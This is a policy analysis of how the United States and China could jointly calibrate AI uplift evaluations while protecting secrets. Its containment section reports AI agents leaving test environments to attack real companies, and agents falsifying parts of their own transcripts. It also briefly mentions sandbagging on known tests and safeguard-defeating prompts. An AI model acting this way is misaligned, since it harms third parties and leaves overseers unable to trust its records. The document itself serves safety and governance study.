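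Testing a single model would not show whether that difference was stable. The results from Korea and Singapore suggest testing several models of different ability, including at least one from each country, since a team might be better at drawing out the abilities of models it knows. Even then, the scores would show only that the methods differed. To find out why, the two teams would have to exchange code and transcripts, as the three institutes did in 2024.

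### No official US–China test

Neither government had announced a joint test of an AI model by early December 2026. They held no formal discussions of AI risks for two years, until their presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue. Some experts on both sides want it to cover testing. Singer wants the two governments to begin with how to evaluate models for extreme risks, and to share advice on organising teams that try to make a model misbehave. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and joint or parallel exercises based on imagined AI incidents.

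Unofficial contacts have gone further, though not as far as testing. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes meetings that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have held since 2019. In 2024 the two institutions published a glossary giving American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The glossary is a modest step, but it is relevant to joint testing because two teams that define a "successful attack" differently would score identical transcripts differently.

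## How could two rivals run a joint uplift evaluation without giving away secrets?

No government has published a plan for a joint US–China uplift evaluation, so the design below is hypothetical. It adapts the 1988 procedure, in which American and Soviet teams took their own instruments to both countries' test sites and measured the same explosions. The goal is to estimate the offset between two countries' methods, meaning how much higher or lower one team's results usually are when both test the same thing.

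Secrets are easy to protect at first, because the two sides can begin with harmless tasks and models that anyone can download. Protecting secrets gets harder as the two sides move towards the closed models and dangerous skills that worry them most.

### Agreeing on models, tasks and volunteers

The two sides would first choose several reference models, starting with open-weight ones from both countries. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators can download such a model and run it on their own computers, so the developer never sees their questions. To confirm that they have the same model, the teams can compare hashes of its files. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the files, and it changes completely if anyone alters them. But developers keep many of the strongest models closed, and an offset measured on open models may not apply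 to those.

The tasks would be harmless proxies with objective results. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, volunteers tried to make a harmless virus that turns cells fluorescent green. They succeeded if a laboratory test found at least 20 billion copies of the virus's genetic material per millilitre. An American and a Chinese laboratory could both check a sample against that standard.

Proxy tasks, however, leave out some of the real work. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers worked in a fully equipped laboratory and never had to set it up or obtain materials. The volunteers also did the steps as separate tasks, some of them simplified. A real weapon-maker might need a model's help most with the parts that the trial omitted. Two teams can still compare their methods on such a task, but the uplift they measure covers only part of the work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting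 standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, concludes that there may be no single best task design, but rivals only need to agree on a design they can both use.

Choosing volunteers is difficult because, as the same standard notes, evaluators cannot recruit terrorists and have to guess which of a terrorist's characteristics matter. The Cambridge volunteers came from the Boston area. About four fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. A Chinese team recruiting in Beijing might find students with different laboratory training, who would probably use the models in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues gave written questions to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and coding tasks to 47 people with scientific backgrounds who could program. Choosing programmers for the coding tasks was sensible, but a difference in uplift between the two groups could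 come from either the people or the tasks. Rivals would need one set of eligibility rules, and should record each volunteer's education, laboratory experience and familiarity with AI.

### Fixing the rules before anyone sees a result

Each side would then file an analysis plan with the other, naming the main measure of uplift, the number of volunteers, the grading rules and how to treat dropouts. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began, and their statistical plan before they learned which volunteers had used AI. They still had to amend several of the rules. For example, after the trial ended but before they knew who was in which group, they cut the standard for making the virus to a fifth of its original level because they had given the volunteers too little of one material to expect more.

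That was a reasonable correction, but a rival could easily mistake such a change for an attempt to improve the result. A joint plan could require both sides to agree to any change before either knows the group assignments.

Each side would also file predictions of its own result and the other's. For the Cambridge trial, experts and experienced forecasters expected 12 percent of people to finish the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it, but the actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. If both governments' predictions were this far off, neither could claim afterwards that it had known the result. A fairly large pilot could show in advance whether the tasks were too hard, as they were in Cambridge.

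Neither side should be able to steer the better volunteers into one group. In Cambridge, an independent statistician assigned people using random numbers that a US government agency publishes, and registered in advance which numbers would count. A Chinese team might not trust an American source, so each side could instead choose a secret number and the two could be added to produce the seed for the random assignment. If each side fixes its number before seeing the other's, the result is unpredictable as long as at least one side is honest.

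### Two teams at two sites

Each team would apply its own method at home and on the other's premises. Working at both sites would show whether the site affects the results, and would let the teams rehearse the procedure for closed models, which a developer might never let out of the country. The visits are not strictly necessary for an open-weight model, since both teams can have a copy, whereas in 1988 each explosion took place at only one site.

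Suppose both teams run the same automated hacking challenges. The American team scores 40 percent in America and 41 percent in China, and the Chinese team scores 32 percent in America and 33 percent in China. The offset between the teams is 8 points at both sites, and changing sites shifts each team's score by only 1 point. If the American score in China fell to 33 percent while the Chinese scores stayed the same, the teams would look for something at the Chinese site that affected only the visitors, such as a faulty connection, unfamiliar equipment or deliberate interference.

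The teams should exchange results at the same moment, because whichever saw the other's figures first could adjust its own. To prevent this, each side should add a long random string to its results file, then send the other a hash of the file. Once both hashes have arrived, the teams exchange files and check them against the hashes. A file altered after it was hashed would no longer match. Without the random string, either team could learn the other's results early by hashing every plausible set of percentages until it found a match.

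The teams would then look for the causes of any offset by exchanging code and transcripts from the harmless tasks, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did in 2024.

### How small an offset could they detect?

Suppose each country runs its own trial of the same model with 150 people per group, and 25 percent succeed without the model and 40 percent with it. The standard error of each country's estimate of uplift is

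√(0.25 × 0.75 / 150 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 150) = 0.053,

or about 5.3 percentage points. The offset is one estimate minus the other, so it contains the random error of both:

√(5.3² + 5.3²) ≈ 7.5 points.

If the two countries' methods are equivalent, their estimates will differ by less than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, or about 15 points, in 95 percent of cases. A gap smaller than that is therefore no evidence that the methods differ. Since the uplift is itself 15 points, one country could report almost none and the other nearly the full amount, and neither could show that anything was wrong.

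Larger trials would help but are expensive. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true offset of 5 points, the two countries would need about 2,700 people per group, or nearly 11,000 in all. At the Cambridge trial's cost per person, that would come to roughly $130 million.

The 1988 teams avoided this problem by measuring the same explosions. The nearest AI equivalent is for both teams to grade the same volunteers' work. If the Americans pass a piece of work and the Chinese fail it, the volunteer's ability cannot explain the disagreement. The graders should not know which volunteers used the model. In Cambridge, volunteers handed in samples under secret codes, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment mixed the groups' samples together.

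If one team grades more strictly than the other and fails an extra 5 percent of the volunteers in each group, it will still measure the same uplift, because the difference between the groups stays the same. Bias distorts the uplift when it affects the groups differently, for example when graders give too much credit to the polished prose of plans that a model helped write.

Suppose the two teams disagree on 5 percent of the work, or 15 of 300 pieces. For those 300 pieces, the teams can calculate exactly how much the grading changes the uplift. The standard error of this offset as an estimate for other volunteers is

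√(0.05 / 150 + 0.05 / 150) = 0.026,

so an offset of more than about 5 points would be hard to put down to chance.

Grading the same work does not test elicitation or recruitment. It is also least informative for tasks that most resemble a yield measurement, because graders have little to disagree about when an instrument counts the living cells.

To compare elicitation, the teams could jointly recruit 450 people and randomly divide them into three groups. One would have no model, one would use the model with the American team's training and tools, and one would use it with the Chinese team's. Any systematic difference between the two groups with the model would then come from elicitation. But results would also vary by chance because the groups contain different people, so the gap would have to exceed about 11 points to be distinguishable from that variation.

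| Comparison | What it tests | Smallest gap that stands out from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trials in each country, 600 people in all | Everything at once | About 15 points |
| One pool of 450 volunteers, with each team training its own group | Elicitation | About 11 points |
| One trial of 300 people, graded by both teams | Grading | About 5 points, if they disagree on 5 percent of the work |

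None of these trials would detect a small difference in elicitation. The teams would need automated tests for that, with an occasional trial to check whether the results carry over to people.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos pilot study, argues instead that uplift studies should describe in detail how an AI system changes what people do, and should not aim for statistical power at all, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Rivals do need a figure for the offset, because without one, each could pick the descriptions that suited it. But watching volunteers could explain an offset much sooner than recruiting thousands more. If one team's volunteers sent photographs of failed experiments to the model every day and the other team's never did, an observer would notice within a week.

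### Applying the offset to the next model

An offset is useful only if it also holds for models that the teams have not tested together. Suppose they run automated tests on four reference models, and the American scores are higher by 4, 6, 9 and 13 points. The average offset is 8 points, with a standard deviation of 3.9. If offsets follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent range for a fifth model is

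8 ± 3.18 × 3.9 × √(1 + 1/4) = 8 ± 14 points.

(The 3.18 is larger than the usual 1.96 because four models give only a rough estimate of the spread.) The American score for the next model could be 22 points higher than the Chinese one or 6 points lower. With ten reference models and the same spread, the range would narrow to 8 ± 9 points. Retesting the same four models would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from how the offset varies between models. Two governments that had tested only one or two models together would know very little about the offset for the next one.

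Each time the teams repeat the exercise, they should include at least one open-weight model they have tested before, because its files never change. If the offset on that model shifts, one of the teams must have changed its methods. If it stays the same but the offset on newer models is different, the newer models are the more likely cause. Daley argues that joint technical testing for AI needs short, revisable cycles, and suggests starting with unofficial exercises or with each country running its own in parallel. The rounds on open-weight models would suit either arrangement.

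### The four risks of cooperating

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which working with a rival on AI safety could backfire. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own side. It could expose other national secrets, such as details of the computer systems a country depends on. It could also give somebody an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software. They rate these risks for four kinds of joint work:

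| Joint work on | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

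The researchers judged evaluations to be slightly worse than verification methods on three of the four risks and the same on the fourth, but they did not measure this. They add that rivals should not necessarily avoid the harder areas.

Their reasons are more informative than the ratings. A verification method confirms what the owner has already declared, so the two sides can restrict it to facts they both know. Writing a protocol mostly means recording existing knowledge. An evaluation is meant to discover what a model can do, and in biology or cyberattacks that takes specialist knowledge that a government may not want to share. In 1988, the host of a nuclear test already had its own figure for the yield, so it learned little about its weapon from the visitors' measurement. A joint uplift evaluation, by contrast, could show both governments at once that a model is more dangerous than either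 had realised.

A joint uplift evaluation would most risk exposing elicitation techniques, dangerous test questions, the parameters of closed models and each country's weaknesses.

### Keeping elicitation techniques private

Elicitation techniques can also make a model more useful outside a test, so a team that shares its best ones may help its rival build better AI. Each side therefore has a reason to withhold them. In 1988 the United States had the opposite incentive, because it wanted CORRTEX to perform as well as possible in front of the Soviets.

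The teams could agree to use only published techniques. They could then share everything and trace the cause of any offset, but the offset would apply to methods that neither government relies on for its own assessments. Or each team could use its private tools and disclose only the scores. This would measure the offset between the methods the governments do rely on, but neither team could trace its cause.

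Testing with both published and private techniques leaks information. If a team scores 30 percent with published techniques and 45 percent with its own, the rival learns how much better the private techniques are, which may be what the team wanted to hide. A government might accept this leak for an old open-weight model but not for a new one.

### Keeping dangerous questions private

*Hashmarks* (2023) explains that evaluators cannot simply publish a test on bioterrorism, because the questions and correct answers together would be a handbook on the subject. Even without the answers, a government's questions could show a rival what its experts know and which steps they consider difficult. Bucknall and colleagues add that a test with a numerical score could guide someone trying to build a model with the dangerous ability it measures.

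Harmless proxies avoid most of this. The two governments could also run their own secret tests on the same open-weight models and exchange only the total scores. But if the scores differed, they couldn't easily tell whether the tests or the elicitation caused the difference, and neither side could inspect the other's questions. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private testing, identifies judging the quality of a secret test from outside as one of the main difficulties. In the international network's 2025 exercise, one wrong file name made a model fail repeatedly, and the evaluators found the error only because they could read the test.

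A panel that both governments trust could read the secret tests and publish only its conclusions and how certain they are. Daley suggests a similar panel for studying how a country might evade an AI agreement, but warns that it would fail if the parties did not trust it to keep their information safe.

Bucknall and colleagues recommend starting with subjects that involve no secrets, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. This rehearsal would test the exchange of results and the procedures for visits, but not whether the two countries' biologists judge a dangerous plan the same way.

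### Testing a model without handing it over

Closed models are harder to evaluate jointly because neither country would give a rival its best model's parameters. Even a model's answers can be sensitive, since a developer can use them to train another model, a practice the US and Chinese governments already argue about.

One option is to run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The evaluator and the model's owner each inspect and approve the test software. The chip then signs a hash of all the software it is running, using a key that depends on secrets the manufacturer built in, and both sides check the signature. The model's owner sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, each through an encrypted connection. The enclave runs the test, releases only the overall scores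 and shuts down.

Some of the software may be secret, such as the code that runs the model. Trask and colleagues let each side black out those parts, as long as the hidden code can use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other side does not need to know exactly what the hidden code does.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes the software. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so no secrets were at risk. Once the enclave was ready, the test took less than two hours. Trask and colleagues describe a 2026 pilot that did involve secrets, in which Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, an AI testing organisation, ran private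 questions on a closed Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Both trials took place among partners who already trusted one another. The enclave's guarantee fails if the chip manufacturer and the company hosting the computer work together against a user. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators depended on the chip manufacturers to keep their questions secret from Google. (Half of the 30 people who wrote the paper work at Google.) A Chinese evaluator would rely on American chip manufacturers and an American host, all subject to American law. With Chinese chips and a Chinese host, an American evaluator would have the same problem. Users also have to trust the lowest layer of the chip's software, because the manufacturer does not publish it.

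*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes small computing clusters that both sides physically guard, with equipment that both have inspected. But it says that much of the technology for verifying AI agreements does not exist yet or has not been tested against determined attackers. For now, a closed frontier model is therefore a poor choice for a first joint evaluation.

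An enclave also makes some errors harder to find. If it releases only scores, the evaluators cannot read the model's answers to see why it failed. They also need proof that the owner has supplied the real model, not a weaker version. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the public version in an enclave too, and checking that its code and parameters match those of the version under test. That works only for a model already in use. Even if the test is secure and the model is authentic, the questions may not measure the danger, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

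### Recording as little as possible

The CORRTEX recorder measured when the weapon's electromagnetic pulse arrived but not the pulse's shape, which carried the secrets. Other agreements also limited what countries could measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a detector that inspectors had under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. Bucknall and colleagues note that the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being flown over could inspect the aircraft first or supply one of its own.

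An AI evaluation could use software that keeps the number of attempts and successes on each task and deletes everything else. Daley calls the general requirement "filterability", meaning that the inspected country should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. He doubts any system can guarantee this against a state. A rival could combine harmless-looking figures with satellite images or company announcements, or save them until better AI can extract more from them. For instance, a model's response time might reveal something about the computers it runs on.

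Recording less also makes mistakes harder to trace. When Singapore's score on the mathematics test in 2024 came out too low, the institutes found the cause by reading transcripts. With only the scores, they would have known little more than that their results differed by over six points.

The teams could compromise by opening a random sample of transcripts from harmless tasks and keeping the rest sealed. In the 2025 exercise, about 13 percent of one model's failures showed signs of technical faults. A sample of 30 failures would include at least one of those with a probability of

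1 − 0.87³⁰ = 0.98.

A sample of that size would probably miss a fault that affected only 1 percent of failures, but such a fault would also have little effect on the score.

A country's own weaknesses are the hardest secret to protect, because the evaluation is partly meant to find them. If the visitors discover a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, they could use it before the developer fixes the problem. Cyber tests should at least use invented networks rather than copies of a real power grid. The two sides could also exchange scores immediately but give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, before anyone circulates the details of a successful attack. The visitors could still tell their own government sooner, so a country should submit a model only if it can accept that risk.

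### Keeping the model inside the test

In 1988 the host had to bury the device deep enough to keep radioactive gas underground. An AI model also needs containment, because in a cyber evaluation it may try to break into other computers, usually with its safeguards switched off.

In 2026, several models acted outside the test environment during such tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic analysed four cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the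 company and the outside firm that built the tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute also had an incident, in a test where it had deliberately given the model internet access.

Those tests were among partners who wanted to cooperate and mostly shared a language. Two rival governments working through interpreters could easily have a similar misunderstanding, with worse consequences. If a Chinese team were testing an American model and the model broke into an American company, the US government might not be able to tell whether the break-in was an accident or an attack disguised as a test.

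Containment therefore has to be part of the agreement. The safest arrangement is a network with no physical connection to the outside, which each team checks for itself before the test begins. People from both sides should watch the test live, and either side should be able to stop it. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet and monitoring its tests live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thought that clear instructions about which systems were off limits might have prevented the attacks. Invented targets should not share a name with real organisations, as one of Anthropic's did. The two governments should agree in advance whom to call if something goes wrong, and who will warn and compensate any victims.

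Investigators would need detailed records after an accident, which conflicts with recording as little as possible. The teams could keep complete logs in a safe with two locks and open it only after an incident. They could not rely on logs that the model could alter, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of some of their own transcripts. A separate device that recorded network traffic and that the model could not access would be more trustworthy.

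Isolation may also make a model's score too low, because a real attacker's model can search the web and download tools. The teams could restore some realism by storing a large collection of websites and software on the isolated network, as long as both used the same copy.

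## Do the United States and China have the political conditions of 1988?

The United States and China mostly lack the political conditions of 1988. The two governments are talking about AI again, and in November 2026 the American side said it expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models. But they have no treaty for such tests to serve, no agreed limit on uplift and no dispute that a better measurement would settle. A joint evaluation is still possible, since both countries can already download and test the same open-weight models, but without these conditions each government has less reason to hold one.

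| What the 1988 experiment rested on | The United States and China in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A signed treaty with a numerical limit of 150 kt | No treaty on AI models and no agreed limit on uplift |
| Governments that owned the nuclear devices and the test sites | Companies own the leading models |
| Rough parity in weapons and testing experience | US officials claim a large lead |
| Leaders who wanted an agreement | Both presidents support a dialogue, but Trump has resisted new rules |
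| A dispute that measurement could address, over whether Soviet tests exceeded the limit | Disputes over chips, copying and open models |

Parity mattered in 1988 because it made the exchange even. Each country had its own shock-wave equipment, and each opened one test site in return for access to the other's. A similar swap of AI models would be uneven. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), reports that Chinese developers publish almost all their models. Leading American developers keep theirs closed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos. If each country let the other test its best released model, China would gain something new, while the United States would gain little that it could not already download.

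A bigger problem may be that the United States and China have no dispute that a measurement could settle. In 1988 the two governments disagreed about the yield of nuclear tests, which a team could measure on site with a cable. Washington and Beijing now argue about chip exports, the copying of American models and the release of open models. Knowing a model's uplift to the nearest percentage point would settle none of these arguments.

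### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two countries held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with little result and no joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article, describes how differently they approached the meeting. The White House and the State Department sent officials who specialised in AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry department that handles relations with North America led the Chinese side, and it saw the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American chip controls. That November, however, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

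MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the Geneva discussion drifted into politics and trade because the delegations were mismatched. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union both sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories, who could at least discuss each other's instruments.

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said it would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors". The dialogue first met in September, around the time Bessent saw the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the meeting was part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, where tariffs and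 export restrictions can easily crowd out technical work on testing.

At their Washington summit later that month, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' accounts differ even on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese list of outcomes (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026) still calls the technology AI, gives the subject of the dialogue as "risks and benefits", and does not mention testing.

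Testing was on the American agenda by 10 November. In remarks prepared for a New York audience, Bessent said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the news report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His statement is the clearest public sign that either government wants to discuss evaluation methods with the other, although exchanging practices could mean only swapping documents.

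Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work, and Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. There appears to be no public account of what, if anything, they said about testing. Their next meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

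Seven months without a joint AI test is not unusually slow, since eleven months passed between the 1987 agreement to resume talks and the first explosion in 1988. But within about four months of that agreement, a Soviet delegation was in Nevada to plan the visits. Neither the United States nor China has announced similar preparations for AI.

### What supporters want from the talks

Most analysts who favour talks want testing on the agenda, but they disagree about what it should lead to. Singer, writing for Carnegie, would start with testing because neither country has worked out how to do it well. AI developers have few standard tests like the crash tests that carmakers run before selling a car, and after a model's release, its developer can update it and users can discover new abilities.

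Singer argues that neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also wants American developers to help their government decide what is safe to discuss. These limits suit an exchange of general advice better than a calibration, because in a calibration the teams need to find out why their results differ.

MacCarthy and Schonander also want officials to compare testing protocols, but without bargaining. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, in which each country adopts a safety measure because it finds the measure useful, and asks for nothing in return. Restrictions on releasing models might follow, but only after regular contact had restored a minimum of trust.

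They think others expect too much. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that would probably place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested a crisis mechanism with "red lines" for cyber operations and biosecurity, among other things. A joint evaluation would fall between these proposals and purely parallel work. It would not require either country to restrict a model, but the two sides would have to negotiate over tasks, access and secrecy.

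The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, is more ambitious than Brookings. Its proposal for the September talks, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes a working group on how each country uses testing and restrictions to slow the most advanced AI development. It argues that this requires self-interest rather than trust. An AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and Chinese leaders probably think such an AI would most likely come from a hurried American laboratory.

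The same paper quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, and recommends that the working group explore what it means. If Beijing is serious, this may be the closest either government has come to suggesting a joint evaluation. The 1988 measurements were comparable because both countries' teams measured the same explosions, but the proposal's wording does not make clear whether both teams would test the same AI model.

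### What Chinese experts and state media want

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University favours narrow technical exchanges, partly because she considers a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic". She is especially concerned about AI that enables non-state groups to mount cyber or biological attacks, since those risks cross borders. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons by adding red lines that both countries accept and more detailed methods for assessing risk. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises both views.

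Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objects to frameworks that Washington defines alone. She also wants exchanges to be reciprocal and to concentrate on high-risk subjects, and she warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific contact. A joint evaluation could meet her conditions if the two countries wrote its rules together, but not if the United States simply invited Chinese scientists to adopt American tests.

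China Central Television, the state broadcaster, took a harder line in a post before the September talks. It called for distinguishing a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and said the United States should investigate its own AI companies and subject them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress replies that much of this is already happening. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The think tank concedes that it is unclear whether the federal government is investigating.

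### The case against guardrails

Trump told Fox News in May that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other". He also said the United States was leading "by a lot". In September he told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of his talks with Xi he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these remarks with Bessent's quieter diplomacy that same week, when he proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

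Bessent also has doubts. On 8 September he ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". After Shenzhen he said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

Most of this is opposition to slowing down AI development, and comparing test results would not slow it down. The Reagan administration had no intention of giving up nuclear testing when it agreed to the 1988 experiment, so a president who dislikes limits might still accept a joint measurement. A joint measurement might even appeal to an administration worried about the use of Chinese models in cyberattacks, because Chinese evaluators may know how to get better performance from those models.

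Technical help for a competitor is a more serious concern. McGuire wants tighter export controls to preserve the American lead, but he does not think they rule out cooperation on safety if the talks stay narrow and exclude export controls. Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander all oppose easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The Commerce Department tightened the controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

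### The distillation dispute

The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that Washington accuses China of copying American AI through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and that China denies it. The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, when White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation. The US government followed with a cybersecurity warning in September. According to the Center for American Progress, Beijing complains that American export controls are an attempt to hold back Chinese development.

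A Chinese evaluation team would also collect an American model's answers, so the developer would have reason to be wary. But a small test produces only a few thousand answers, and the two sides could agree to release only the scores.

An uplift evaluation could not resolve the dispute, because it measures what a model can do, not how the developer trained it. In 1988 the accusation of cheating was about the same quantity that the teams measured, so the result had some bearing on it. AI negotiators may at best be able to keep distillation and chip controls from taking up all their time, as the Center for American Progress urges.

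### Companies own the models

The US Energy Department could invite Soviet scientists to Nevada because it ran the test site and was responsible for the device. Its counterparts today would have to persuade or compel a company to grant similar access.

The US government has shown that it can keep a model off the market. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an export-control order restricting foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public for several weeks. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The government can block a release with an order alone, but a joint evaluation would need the developer's engineers, computers and knowledge of the model. An unwilling company could easily make the visiting evaluators' work difficult.

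Some owners say they want governments to be able to check on one another. In September Amodei told the UN Security Council that countries should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet a regime of extensive testing and verification, so these proposals also suit the companies commercially. Amodei's refusal to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos suggests his support for verification does not yet include letting Chinese testers examine his best model. An older closed model might be easier to obtain.

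### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and neither government can withdraw it. A joint evaluation that then found a large uplift would come too late to prevent the release. Testing before release is much more useful, and Bessent proposed discussing it. But every unreleased model is closed, even if its developer plans to publish it. Published models are therefore the easiest to test jointly, even though the results can change the least.

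A late result could still show governments where they needed other protections, such as the better physical security at biological laboratories that Singer recommends. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two countries could also work together on making open models safer, a problem that remains unsolved because users can alter a model without its developer's knowledge. They advise against pressing China to give up open models. Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry, and Washington encourages open models too. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open models, but American technology companies objected.

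A high uplift would not settle whether a model should be public, either. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his staff from using them for defence. His staff used an open Chinese model instead. Governments would want to know how much a model helps defenders as well as attackers, but an uplift evaluation normally measures only the help to attackers.

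### No agreed limit on uplift

The 150 kt limit gave the 1988 measurements a purpose, because a reading above it could indicate a violation. No comparable limit exists for AI. Suppose the United States and China agreed that developers should not release a model with an uplift of more than 10 percentage points on some task. Suppose also that American tests usually gave results 5 points higher than Chinese tests of the same model. The American team might then report 12 points and the Chinese team 7, so only the American team would find a violation. If the teams had measured the offset beforehand, both governments would at least know why their results differed.

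The two countries would still have to decide whose scale to use for the limit. One solution is to write the test into the agreement and define the limit as a score on a named procedure with specified volunteers and tools. The 1990 protocol similarly defined a standard test that CORRTEX could measure reliably. But a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test, so the procedure would have to include tasks the developer had not seen.

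States can agree on a limit even if no particular number has a scientific basis, as Nixon and Brezhnev did with the 150 kt limit. They could settle on it because they agreed on what they were limiting. China Central Television's request to define a genuine security threat is an earlier step in the same process, and the Center for American Progress thinks Washington should take it up.

### The secret American framework

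An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" under which AI companies work with the US government on the risks of new models. The administration has not published the framework, and in early November The Information reported that it was still refusing to release information about it. The Center for American Progress describes the framework as a secret licensing system in practice and reports that campaigners have sued for its release. China therefore has no declared American method to compare with its own, at least for the tests that influence whether an American model reaches the market.

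CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, publishes evaluations of Chinese models, so Chinese scientists have some American methods to examine. But they cannot tell whether officials use the same methods and standards on American models before release. So they might learn little about the decisions that matter most by calibrating against CAISI's published tests.

Secrecy did not prevent the 1988 experiment. Washington exchanged measurements with Moscow but refused to publish them at home. Bessent could likewise share testing practices with Beijing in private, but Congress and outside scientists would then have no way to judge whether the exchange was useful.

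Publishing the harmless parts would be simpler. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might gain by publishing its research on controlling AI even if China did not reciprocate, since Chinese developers could use it to make their models safer. The think tank makes this argument only for alignment and control research, but the same reasoning applies fairly well to grading rules and statistical methods, which reveal little about how to build a weapon.

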